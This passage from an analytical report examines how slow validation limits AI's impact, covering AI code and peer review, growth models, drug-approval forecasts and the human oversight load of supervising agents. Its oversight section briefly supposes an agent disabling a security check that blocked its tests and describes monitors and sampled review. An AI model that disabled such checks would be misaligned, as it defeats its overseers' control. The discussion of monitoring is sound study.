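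The effect on quality is less clear. Zhong and colleagues looked for warning signs in the review process, such as very large changes or missing explanations. Between 69% and 76% of pull requests reviewed only by people had at least one, compared with 78–94% for most kinds of review involving AI. Most of the difference came from one sign, a single reviewer handling at least half of an author's pull requests. An AI that reviews every pull request will trigger this warning however good its reviews are. The study found that AI review was often faster, but it didn't count the bugs that reached users, so we can't tell from it whether AI review was better or worse.

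It does show how the speedup happened. When an agent started the review or several agents took part, the agents usually inspected the code and posted a summary, and a person replied with one short comment. In one case the person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me," and the project merged the change. An approval like this adds little to the AI's own check.

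### AI referees

The best evidence for AI referees comes from *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026). The researchers collected 134 reviews that well-paid experts had written of 124 draft papers, and had Claude Opus 4.8 review the same drafts. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, compared the reviews without being told who wrote them. The AI reviews won on every criterion and made incorrect claims about a third as often. Because an AI judge might prefer AI writing, the researchers also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style and asked former journal editors to judge a sample, and the AI reviews still won.

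The reviewers in this study, however, only had to help authors improve their drafts. AI has done worse in tests closer to deciding which papers to publish. *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026) gave four models 200 articles that leading journals had already published. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of them, and another for all of them. Published articles can have faults, so a harsh verdict isn't necessarily wrong, but the models can't all be right when they disagree this much. When Hamroun planted a serious flaw in each article, the best model caught 60.5% of the flaws and the worst caught 17%.

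*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) also found that AI referees missed errors, gave inflated scores and described figures they had not been given. Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, raised AI referees' scores without changing the science, so a journal that relied on such scores could reward authors for changes that don't improve their work.

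Human referees may miss even more than 40% of planted flaws. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a major conference in which only one of 79 human reviews mentioned a planted flaw. In *PRISM* (2026), a test of AI reviewers, the most thorough AI reviewer found 64% of the critical flaws, compared with 31% for human reviews. But papers usually get several human reviews, and three referees who each independently found 31% would together find about 67%.

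AI is therefore already useful as an extra referee, and may be better than a typical person at finding flaws. It isn't yet a safe replacement for the whole panel, mainly because different models give such different verdicts and because authors can influence those verdicts.

### When reviewers share blind spots

The calculation for three referees assumed that each one's misses were independent of the others'. The same assumption matters when AI checks AI. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss only 10% of 10%, or 1%. If they have identical blind spots, the second reviewer finds nothing that the first missed, and the pair still miss 10%. For cases in between:

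share missed by both = m² + correlation × m × (1 − m)

Here m is the share that each reviewer misses, and the correlation runs from 0 for independent misses to 1 for identical ones. With m = 10%, a program with 1,000 faults would keep this many:

| Correlation | Faults that both reviewers miss |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 55 |
| 1 | 100 |

Even a correlation of 0.2 between reviewers' misses almost triples the number of faults that get through. Adding more reviewers may not help much. Suppose no available model can detect 3% of faults, and each model independently misses enough of the rest to bring its total miss rate to 10%. Two models together would miss about 3.5% of faults, and a hundred would still miss 3%.

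Teams can reduce the correlation by using different kinds of checks. Models from different companies may have different weaknesses, though they learn from much of the same material. Running the code or reproducing an attack is usually better than asking for another opinion, because the result doesn't depend on a model's judgment. The Riemann proof had checkers in several programming languages for a similar reason. Adding reviewers also produces more false alarms. If two independent reviewers each wrongly object to 10% of sound work, 19% of sound work will receive at least one objection.

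People can share the AI's blind spots too, although Catalini and colleagues treat human validation as the safe alternative. A developer who reads an AI's summary and skips the code will probably miss whatever the summary leaves out. Adding the developer's approval to the AI's makes the review look more independent than it is.

### Who answers for a mistake

AI validation can fail to settle a question even when the reviewers are based on different models. In autumn 2026, an anonymous author had two AI agents, one based on Claude and the other on ChatGPT, redo analyses by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman. A third agent checked the results. Kelkar (2026) reports in *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI* that the author published a list of alleged problems but no data or code, and Zucman rejected the criticism. Outsiders couldn't repeat the checks, and nobody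 had put their name to them. If a journal had published the criticism, its editors would at least have had to defend or withdraw it.

Companies can take responsibility for their AI's mistakes by agreeing to pay for them. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Catalini told Murray that the firms able to understand and insure these risks will be the ones that profit. To set a price, an insurer needs to know how often the AI is wrong, which it can estimate from a random sample. If people check 300 results and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. The sample is the same size whether the AI produced 30,000 results or 30 million, so this kind of human validation doesn't have to grow with the AI's output.

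AI validation works well when mistakes are minor and independent of each other, like small billing errors that a company can refund. If one mistake could cause a disaster, a 1% error rate is far too high. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million checks that find no mistakes.

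## What the shift means for forecasting AI's impact

If AI designs molecules or writes code ten times faster in 2031 than it does now but validation stays slow, the number of finished drugs or programs may barely increase. It may increase greatly if AI also takes over validation, as it largely has for formal proofs.

Forecasts for the whole economy also differ, and in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) thinks the disagreement is mostly about how seriously bottlenecks will limit growth. He notes that AI researchers and company heads expect large effects within decades or even years, while economists publish papers in which AI makes output 4% higher by 2040.

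### The argument for slow impact

The case for expecting AI's impact to grow more slowly than its capability has three premises:

1. The benefit needs every stage of the pipeline.
2. At least one downstream stage can grow only slowly.
3. Nothing replaces that stage or bypasses it.

If all three are true, the minimum rule implies that once the slow stage limits throughput, the benefit can't grow faster than that stage does. While validators still have time to spare, output can grow as fast as generation.

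The best objection to the first premise is that people often get part of the benefit from unfinished work. A company gains from unreviewed code that happens to work, and a faster algorithm saves time before anyone understands it. The premise is much stronger in medicine, because doctors can't normally prescribe a drug that no regulator has approved.

The second premise is doubtful wherever money can buy capacity, because people have a reason to invest in a stage that limits output. Microsoft more than doubled its monthly security fixes between July and October 2026, and AAAI nearly tripled its reviewing committee in a year. A stage whose capacity looks fixed may only be underfunded. But money can't quickly produce volunteers who know an old program well, or shorten a year of follow-up on a patient.

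The third premise is the most vulnerable, because AI may replace the slow stage. Two models suggest why this could take a long time. In Farboodi, Koh and Xia's *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), AI gets better at a task by using data that the economy produces in doing that task and related ones. Automation can be quick at first, but people keep a long tail of tasks that AI could do, because people are cheaper at the going price of computing. The share of tasks left to people shrinks as a power law. If it shrank in inverse proportion to time, for example, and reached 10% after 10 years, it would reach 5% after 20 years and 1% only after 100. This result leaves out investment in new capital, and growth eventually explodes when the model includes it.

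Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, argues that physical work takes far more computing power to automate than office work does. In his example, AI takes over cognitive tasks after 11.5 years and physical tasks after 92. His inputs are rough guesses, and he assumes computing power grows by only about 22% a year. If it doubled every year instead, the same calculation would give about 3 years for cognitive tasks and 27 for physical ones. Physical tasks would still come later, but the delay would shrink from about 80 years to 24, enough to greatly change a forecaster's plans.

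The argument holds in some fields much better than in others:

| Field | Does the benefit need every stage? | Does the slow stage grow slowly? | Can anything replace or bypass it? | Does the argument hold? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flaws in open-source software | Mostly, though workarounds help for a while | Yes, where volunteers do the repairs | Partly, if maintainers accept patches written by AI | Yes, for now |
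| Flaws in a rich company's own software | Mostly | No | Partly | Weakly |
| New software features | No, since a team can skip review | Fairly slowly | Partly, with AI reviewers | For teams that insist on careful review |
| Correct proofs | Yes, since an unchecked proof may be wrong | Not with AI writing the formal version | Yes, with proof checkers | No |
| Proofs that mathematicians understand | Yes | Yes | Partly, if AI explains them well | Probably |
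| New drugs | Yes | Yes | Very little so far | Yes |

### How much a scarce input holds back output

The three premises treat each stage as either essential or not, but an abundant input can often make up for some of the shortage of another. If AI writes more tests, for example, a team may manage with fewer reviewers. Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output:

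Y = (½x₁^ρ + ½x₂^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is output, and x₁ and x₂ are the inputs, such as generation and validation. Both inputs start at 1, so output does too. ρ (rho) sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually report it as the elasticity of substitution, which is 1/(1 − ρ). An elasticity of zero gives the minimum rule, and a very high one means the inputs are almost interchangeable.

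Suppose generation rises from 1 to 10 while validation stays at 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, and output is 1 / (½ × 1/10 + ½ × 1) = 1 / 0.55 = 1.82. Even infinite generation would only remove the 0.05 from the denominator, so output can never exceed 1 / 0.5 = 2. With an elasticity of 1, ρ is 0 and the formula becomes the square root of x₁ × x₂. Output is √10, or 3.16, and grows without limit as generation rises.

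| Elasticity of substitution | Output when one input rises tenfold | Output when it rises a thousandfold | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 31.6 | None |
| 2 | 4.33 | 266 | None |

Two forecasters can therefore agree on how much AI will increase generation and still disagree about its effect on output. If both expect generation to rise a thousandfold, the one who assumes an elasticity of 0.5 expects output to double, while the one who assumes 1 expects it to rise more than thirtyfold. After a tenfold rise in generation, their predictions differ by less than a factor of two, which is hard to detect when many other things are changing.

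Spending gives a more direct way to estimate the elasticity. In a competitive market, an elasticity below 1 means generation's share of total spending falls as generation becomes abundant. After the tenfold rise, that share falls from 50% to 9% at an elasticity of 0.5, stays at 50% at an elasticity of 1, and rises to 76% at an elasticity of 2. So if companies spend a growing share of their budgets on review and trials while generation gets cheaper, the elasticity is probably below 1. This test can mislead if AI is also taking over new tasks, because that raises AI's share of spending whatever the elasticity.

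The elasticity also depends on how long people have to adjust. A team that suddenly gets ten times as much code can't do much with it in the first week, but over a year it can write better tests or check several AI steps at once, as in the model by Demirer and colleagues. An elasticity measured soon after AI arrives may therefore be too low for a long-range forecast.

### Growth with weak links

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, is the best-known defender of low elasticities, and he calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". The blog post *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) quotes his observation that a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. Jones (2026) explains in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*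 that computers can do a calculation almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which calculation to do. He concludes that growth will speed up a lot only after AI has removed the vast majority of weak links.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out what would happen if AI became infinitely good at some tasks and everything else stayed the same:

output after / output before = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

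Here s is the share of the economy's spending that goes to those tasks, and σ is the elasticity. Software is about 2% of the US economy. Infinitely productive software would raise output by 2% at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less than 1% at 0.3, the value they prefer. They also consider automating half of all paid work, which accounts for about a third of the economy. That would raise output by a little under 20% at an elasticity of 0.3, by 50% at 0.5, and to 3.4 times its old level at 0.75. Even infinitely productive automation of 95% of tasks would raise output to about 3.6 times its old level at an elasticity of 0.3.

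They then simulate the future, with automation producing new ideas and the ideas producing more automation. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, people are 13% richer than they would have been with steady growth. In the faster scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. (An infinite income means that the model has broken down, not that anyone expects one.)

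The model's historical basis is less solid than it may appear from these numbers. To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one over the decades. From these estimates, they calculate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If ChatGPT's estimate of the pace of automation was twice the true figure, the 3.6 falls to 0.1. They also assume the elasticity of 0.3, although they cite a separate estimate of 0.4–0.5 for capital and labour, which is still well below 1.

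Some critics accept the model but dispute its assumptions about how soon automation will arrive. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, because its author thinks automation will come earlier than even the fast scenario assumes.

### When growth could still explode

Economists call growth explosive when the growth rate keeps rising, so that a model's output becomes infinite at a definite date. A low elasticity delays this but doesn't rule it out. An approximate formula in Jones and Tonetti's paper implies that growth eventually explodes if the share of tasks left to people shrinks by more than about 1.75% a year, assuming that no task stays with people forever. They estimate that the share shrinks by 1.7% a year in US business as a whole and by 4% in the computer industry. So even in their model, a modest speedup in automation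 could eventually make growth explosive, though the effect might take decades to show.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, think explosive growth could happen much sooner. They model research in several sectors, where better technology in one makes research in the others more productive. Higher output also pays for more research. But ideas get harder to find, which works against both effects. Growth explodes if the two feedback loops together are stronger than these diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on recent AI progress, growth explodes within six years when AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

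The condition about the speed of feedback is easier to meet in software research, where a test may take hours, than in chip manufacturing or medicine, where researchers have to build something or treat patients before they learn whether an idea works. Many drugs spend more than six years in trials, so an explosion within six years would have to come mainly from sectors with faster tests.

An earlier review, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, but that high confidence wasn't justified. Three years later, people still disagree about two of the open questions it listed: how strictly governments would regulate AI and how much physical bottlenecks would slow production.

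*GATE* (2025), a model from the research group Epoch AI, lets users test their own assumptions. One part of the model turns investment into computing power and better algorithms, another turns those into automated tasks, and a third turns automation into economic output, some of which is reinvested in AI. Users can change how well AI and human work substitute for each other, how expensive it is to build capital quickly, and how much computing power full automation requires. They can also choose whether people whose tasks AI takes over move to other tasks or stop working.

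Epoch AI acknowledges several simplifications in its model. The set of tasks is fixed, so no new kinds of work appear, and the model leaves out productivity growth from sources other than AI. An imaginary planner makes all the investment decisions to maximise the value of people's consumption over time. Because its set of tasks is so simple, the model is better suited to studying how sensitive growth is to bottlenecks in general than to predicting what happens in a field where one stage, such as drug trials, is hard to speed up.

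### Organisational change as the pace-setter

Growth models usually describe bottlenecks as tasks that machines can't yet do. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, focus more on organisations. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves.

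Kapoor and colleagues place this view between two others. Some people expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle, so they pay little attention to the obstacles. Others recognize the obstacles but want to keep professions and rules as they are. In the example of drug development, one side predicts that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, and the other replies that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the reply but think people should also ask whether computer simulations could replace some tests and whether regulators could work differently.

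The rentosertib trial fits their view fairly well, since waiting for the last patient's outcome takes only one of its three planned years. The patch rates fit too. Companies that used Claude to repair their own code fixed flaws far faster than open-source projects did, which suggests that the organisation mattered at least as much as the AI. The people who maintain Lean and its library certified the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis the day after its release in November 2026. That speed might seem to contradict that view, but it was possible only because mathematicians had already spent years building the library and agreeing on how to state the theorem.

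The view has less to say about limits that no organisation can change, such as how long a disease takes to progress. It could also become impossible to refute if its supporters called every delay organisational. To be useful for forecasting, each of these positions has to rule something out:

| Position | What would count against it |
| --- | --- |
| Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario | Income per person grows by 4% a year or more through the 2030s while people still do many essential tasks |
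| Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario | Growth is still near 2% in 2030 |
| Davidson and colleagues | AI does nearly all software research and a rising share of other research, but after several years those other fields are no more productive |
| Epoch AI's GATE, with settings chosen in advance | Computing power grows as predicted, but automation or output doesn't |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Finished results jump soon after a better model appears, in fields where organisations and rules haven't changed |

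National growth figures will settle some of this slowly. In Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario, the economy follows almost the same path for 75 years whether AI eventually automates every task or leaves 3% of tasks to people forever. Data on particular pipelines should be informative much sooner.

### A method for forecasting finished results

A forecaster can apply all this to one field at a time:

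1. **Map the stages.** List everything that has to happen between an AI system's output and the benefit, including steps that currently cause no delay.
2. **Measure capacity and backlog.** Find out how much each stage can finish per month at the required standard, how much is waiting, and how much of it is any good.
3. **Estimate how fast capacity can grow.** Ask what limits each stage. Money can remove some limits within months, while training experts takes years.
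4. **Allow for replacement and bypass.** Estimate the chance that AI takes over a slow stage, that people start to skip it, or that a new rule removes it.
5. **Predict finished results.** Forecast patches that users have installed or drugs that regulators have approved, not reports or molecules.

The third step also shows when the constraint will move. In the three-stage example, AI generates 100 units a day, validation can handle 15 and deployment can handle 40. If validation capacity grows by 50% a year, it reaches 40 after about two years and five months. Output grows by 50% a year until then, and then levels off at 40 unless deployment capacity has grown too.

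Counting finished results can still overstate AI's benefit if each result becomes less valuable. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models companies that use AI for research. AI makes ambitious projects easier, but it also helps competitors replace a new product sooner, which reduces the reward for those projects. Under some conditions, companies switch to smaller improvements once AI does enough of the research. Innovations then come more often, but each adds less.

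Forecasters need to map the stages that lead to harm separately, because they may differ from the stages that lead to benefits. Jones points out that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, since damaging one link can stop a whole chain. Forecasters who expect slow benefits therefore shouldn't assume that harms will also be slow.

### How many AI-assisted drugs will have approval by 2031?

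Drug development is a good test of the method because the slow stages are well known. The question is how many AI-assisted drugs will have won approval from at least one country's main drug regulator by the end of 2031. "AI-assisted" means AI played a substantial part in finding the target or designing the molecule, so zasocitinib counts.

Suppose a regulator takes ten months to review a drug, the company needs six months to prepare its application, and Phase III takes three years. A drug approved in December 2031 then needs Phase III results by about August 2030 and has to start Phase III by about August 2027. Almost every drug that can meet that date is already in trials. A molecule that AI designs next year can't meet it, because it would have only a few months to get through animal tests and two phases of human trials. Better AI can therefore affect the 2031 approval total mainly by speeding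 up trials that are under way or about to start.

Three drugs are far enough along to consider individually. Zasocitinib is awaiting the FDA's decision, and GB-0895 and rentosertib are in Phase III trials that should have results well before August 2030.

The number of others has to be estimated. According to the ASCO abstract, 60 AI-enabled drugs had completed Phase I and 8 of them had also completed Phase II, leaving 52 that had not. If companies take 35 of these through Phase II, a third succeed, and 40% of the successful ones start Phase III by August 2027, the estimate is about 5 drugs. More pessimistic assumptions (20 drugs, with a quarter succeeding and a quarter of those starting Phase III in time) give about 1, and more optimistic ones (all 52, with 40% succeeding and 60% of those starting in time) give about 12.

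| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that a regulator approves zasocitinib | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Other drugs in Phase III by August 2027, besides GB-0895 and rentosertib | 1 | 5 | 12 |
| Chance that each drug in Phase III wins approval by the end of 2031 | 25% | 40% | 60% |
| Expected approvals by the end of 2031 | 1.6 | 3.7 | 9.4 |

In the middle column, for example, zasocitinib contributes 0.9 and the seven drugs in Phase III contribute 7 × 0.4 = 2.8. A reasonable forecast is three or four approvals, with a range of one to ten. Even with the low assumptions, the chance of no approvals is only about 8%, mostly because zasocitinib is so close to approval.

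For 2031 alone, the forecast is about one approval, with a range of zero to four. If rentosertib's results arrive in October 2029, the same schedule puts its approval in about February 2031. The estimate also assumes that half of the later drugs that succeed are approved that year.

Several things could push the total outside the range. If AI shortened recruitment and paperwork by six months, drugs could start Phase III as late as February 2028 and a few more would qualify. Regulators could also accept early measurements for some serious diseases without waiting for a drug to finish Phase III. The total could also be lower, because companies may run out of money or drop drugs that work but wouldn't sell.

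The definition of "AI-discovered" may matter more than any of these. AIAIAI.FYI notes that there is no agreed standard for the term. If AI must have both found the target and designed the molecule, rentosertib is the only one of the three leading drugs that counts, and the total could easily be zero or one. If any use of AI during development is enough, most new drugs may qualify by 2031. A bet on this question therefore needs an agreed definition first.

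Readers can check the forecast long before 2031 by counting the AI-assisted drugs in Phase III in August 2027. If there are 15 instead of the 7 in the middle column, the expected total rises from about 4 to about 7.

### Reading impact straight from benchmarks

Forecasts based only on how many drugs AI can generate will overestimate approvals, because trials can take in a limited number of drugs and each drug takes time to get through them. The number of AI-designed programmes in trials grew about sevenfold between late 2023 and early 2026. If that growth continued until 2031, a forecaster who ignored these limits would expect roughly 10,000 programmes and, at the usual success rate of about 6%, some 600 approvals.

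Forecasts based on benchmarks have the same problem. A benchmark measures how well AI performs a task under test conditions, and that task is usually one stage of the pipeline or part of one. In METR's study, maintainers would have rejected about half the AI-written fixes that passed the tests, and someone would still have needed to release and install the rest. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a similar case in medicine. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests and badly in hospitals.

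Benchmarks are still useful inputs to a forecast. A better score may mean that AI produces candidates faster, that a larger share of them is sound, or that AI is good enough to do some of the checking. Each of these changes a different number in the forecast. If validation is the bottleneck, a larger share of sound candidates can raise output even when producing more candidates wouldn't.

### Treating today's constraint as permanent

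The opposite mistake is to assume that the slow stage will stay slow. In 2024, when Buzzard began to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, it was reasonable to expect such work to take people years. Two years later, AI agents did it in 11 days, so a forecast that treated human translation as a fixed limit on machine-checked mathematics would have been badly wrong.

When a constraint disappears, output can jump, because the backlog is released along with the new work. Suppose a team can validate 10 candidates a day but receives 30, and this goes on for two years. The backlog reaches 14,600. Then AI raises validation capacity to 100 a day:

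| Period | Arrivals per day | Validated per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two years before the change | 30 | 10 |
| About seven months after it | 30 | 100 |
| From then on | 30 | 30 |

Output rises overnight from 10 a day to 100. Only 30 arrive each day, so the backlog of 14,600 shrinks by 70 a day and is cleared after 14,600 / 70 = 209 days, when output falls to 30 a day. A forecast based on the two slow years would miss the jump, while one based on the seven fast months would predict more than three times the lasting rate. Jones and Tonetti's model has no stock of unfinished work, so it can't produce this kind of jump.

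Firefox may have gone through something similar. Its code contained flaws that nobody had found, and when AI made them easy to find, Mozilla fixed over ten times as many in one version as it had two versions earlier. If those fixes removed a large share of the flaws that had built up, the number of fixes should fall in later versions even if the AI keeps improving.

A large backlog can produce a jump only if the waiting items are still useful when their turn comes and later stages have room for them. A bug report, for example, may describe code that has since changed. If AI wrote good patches for every flaw in Anthropic's queue and maintainers accepted them all within a month, thousands of patches would reach administrators at once, and many would wait there instead. In medicine, even if the number of patients willing to join trials suddenly doubled, no extra drugs would be approved that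 month. They would arrive years later, after their trials had finished, and a forecaster might easily credit them to whatever AI model was new at the time.

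## What the shift means for people who oversee AI systems

When AI agents do more than people can check, finished work comes out more slowly than it could, and the agents may also do things that nobody has time to look at. The second problem falls on the people responsible for the agents. Oversight load, the human time needed to supervise AI at a stated standard, has a simple formula:

oversight load = actions × share reviewed × time per review

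Suppose agents take 10,000 actions a week and people review 5% of them for six minutes each. Those 500 reviews take 50 hours, a little more than one full-time job. If the agents then take 100,000 actions a week, reviewing them to the same standard takes 500 hours, or twelve to thirteen full-time reviewers. A company with only 50 hours for review must cut the share it reviews to 0.5% or the time per review to 36 seconds.

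### Checking the product and supervising the system

A code reviewer or a referee validates a product, but supervising an agent also means watching how it works. An agent might repair a bug correctly but switch off a security check that was blocking its tests, and someone who reads only the finished repair would approve it.

The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Good monitoring can catch an unauthorised action even when the final product is fine.

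Supervision usually grows faster than validation. If an agent takes 200 steps to write one pull request, there is one product to validate but 200 actions to supervise. In the model by Demirer and colleagues, only the last of several AI steps is checked. This reduces validation, but somebody still has to watch the earlier steps if they could do harm.

### How much Anthropic's staff would have to read

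Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's securities filing. In the third quarter, its engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code a day as the 2024 average.

Anthropic estimates that Claude also "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reported. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that the scale used for the estimate runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI does most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise. The share was 26% in August, up from under 1% in February, and Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work Anthropic measured.

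To produce the estimate, Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from its July records and had Claude investigate how staff did them. A separate Claude model then rated how automated the tasks were. Claude's ratings of its own role could be too high or too low, so the exact percentage is less reliable than the finding of a large increase.

Suppose engineers read all of the code in 2024 and still spend the same number of hours reading at the same speed. They would now read 1/45 of today's code, or about 2%.

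Another of Anthropic's studies leads to a similar number. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck for what agents produce. By August, agents' working hours outnumbered employees' by six to one. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the study's estimates of how long an employee would need to read a week of output from their own agents at 250 words a minute. The last column shows how much of it they could read in eight hours:

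| Department | Hours to read a week's output | Share read in eight hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 67% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 31% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 19% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 2% |

Nobody needs to read everything AI systems produce, just as a manager doesn't read every note an employee writes. But an engineer can't read even half of a week's output, because that would take more than the 168 hours in a week.

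Employees have responded by spending more time managing their agents. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* that the share of interactive Claude sessions devoted to such "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22%, and that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for a person. The 80% figure is weaker evidence of a bottleneck because, as Neely (2026) points out in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, it counts a person going home for the night as a delay.

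Anthropic has automated most of the supervision. Its agents made over a billion decisions in August, and a monitoring system that checks actions before they happen blocked about one in 47,000. Another system examines what agents have already done. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which roughly the 50 most urgent go to a person. The times per review in this table are assumptions, chosen to show how the load would change if people did more of the work:

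| What people review | Number | Time per review | Full-time staff needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every decision | 1 billion a month | 5 seconds | About 8,700 |
| Every flagged transcript | 100,000 a week | 10 minutes | About 420 |
| Only the most urgent transcripts | 50 a week | 1 hour | 1 or 2 |

Anthropic has somewhat more than 3,500 employees, too few to glance at every decision even if they all did nothing else. People can easily review 50 out of 100,000 transcripts a week, but whether that is safe depends on how many serious incidents are in the other 99,950.

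### What a small sample can find

If people review a random 2% of changes, they have a 98% chance of missing any particular fault. If there are 50 faults in separate changes, the chance of missing them all is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. The chance of seeing at least one is therefore 64%:

| Share reviewed | Chance of seeing at least one of 50 faults | Chance of seeing a single fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 64% | 2% |
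| 5% | 92% | 5% |
| 10% | 99% | 10% |
| 50% | Almost 100% | 50% |

A small sample is therefore likely to reveal a common problem. If an agent regularly forgets to check users' passwords, reviewers will probably find an example and can then search for the others. The calculation assumes that the faults are spread randomly across the changes. If all 50 are in one change, the chance of seeing any of them falls to 2%.

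Random sampling is very unlikely to catch a rare, disastrous change, such as one that deletes customers' records. To catch one, reviewers need to look first where a fault would do the most damage.

Suppose agents make 10,000 changes a month and people can read 200. A program labels 100 of the changes as high-risk, for example because they affect payments. People read all of those and a random 100 of the other 9,900. If the high-risk group contains 90% of the serious faults, people will read the changes that contain about 90% of them, compared with about 2% if they had picked all 200 at random.

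But if the program mistakes a serious fault for a minor one, people have only about a 1% chance of reading it, half the chance under purely random review. The program can also rate too many changes as serious. If it labels 400 changes as high-risk and people can read only 200, they will miss half of them. Claude overrated the severity of software flaws in this way.

Agents are also poor at showing what is urgent. Hochstein quotes an Anthropic engineer who compares them to children who sound as worried when they want a juice box opened as when they have a bleeding finger.

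The random reviews of changes labelled minor are worth keeping because they check whether the labels are right. After three months, people would have read 300 of these changes. Even if they found no serious faults, the true rate could still be close to 1%, or about 99 serious faults a month.

### Whether reviewers notice what they read

The calculations so far are based on the assumption that a person who reads a faulty change notices the fault. Psychologists have studied for decades how often people miss things while monitoring machines.

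In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, Mackworth (1948) had people watch a pointer move round a dial in small steps and report the occasional double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second. Those who rested every other half-hour kept up their accuracy, but a company that copied this schedule would get only half as many hours of review from each person.

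People also miss more faults when faults are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. Sorting by severity may therefore help in two ways, because reviewers see more of the serious faults and see them often enough to keep expecting them.

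Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when there is evidence against it. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong:

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
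| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped a lot, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group got more than half of the cases wrong. None of these experiments involved reading code or agents' transcripts, so the percentages may not carry over to that work. Still, the results make it risky to assume that a reviewer catches everything.

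Approving an agent's requests probably becomes a habit more easily, because one click ends the interruption. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, normally asks before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users approved 93% of these requests. Neely cites the writer Marek Kowalkiewicz, who says that after twenty requests "you just approve".

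The 93% approval rate doesn't prove that people approve without reading, because a perfectly careful user would approve the same share if 93% of requests were harmless. To tell careful users from careless ones, a company would have to insert some requests that users ought to refuse and count how many they approve. Airports similarly add images of weapons to the X-rays that security staff inspect. Such tests also make dangerous items less rare, which may keep people alert.

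Some users who stop approving each action may have learned to supervise by watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Supervising this way could be better than approving every action by habit, but only if the person actually watches.

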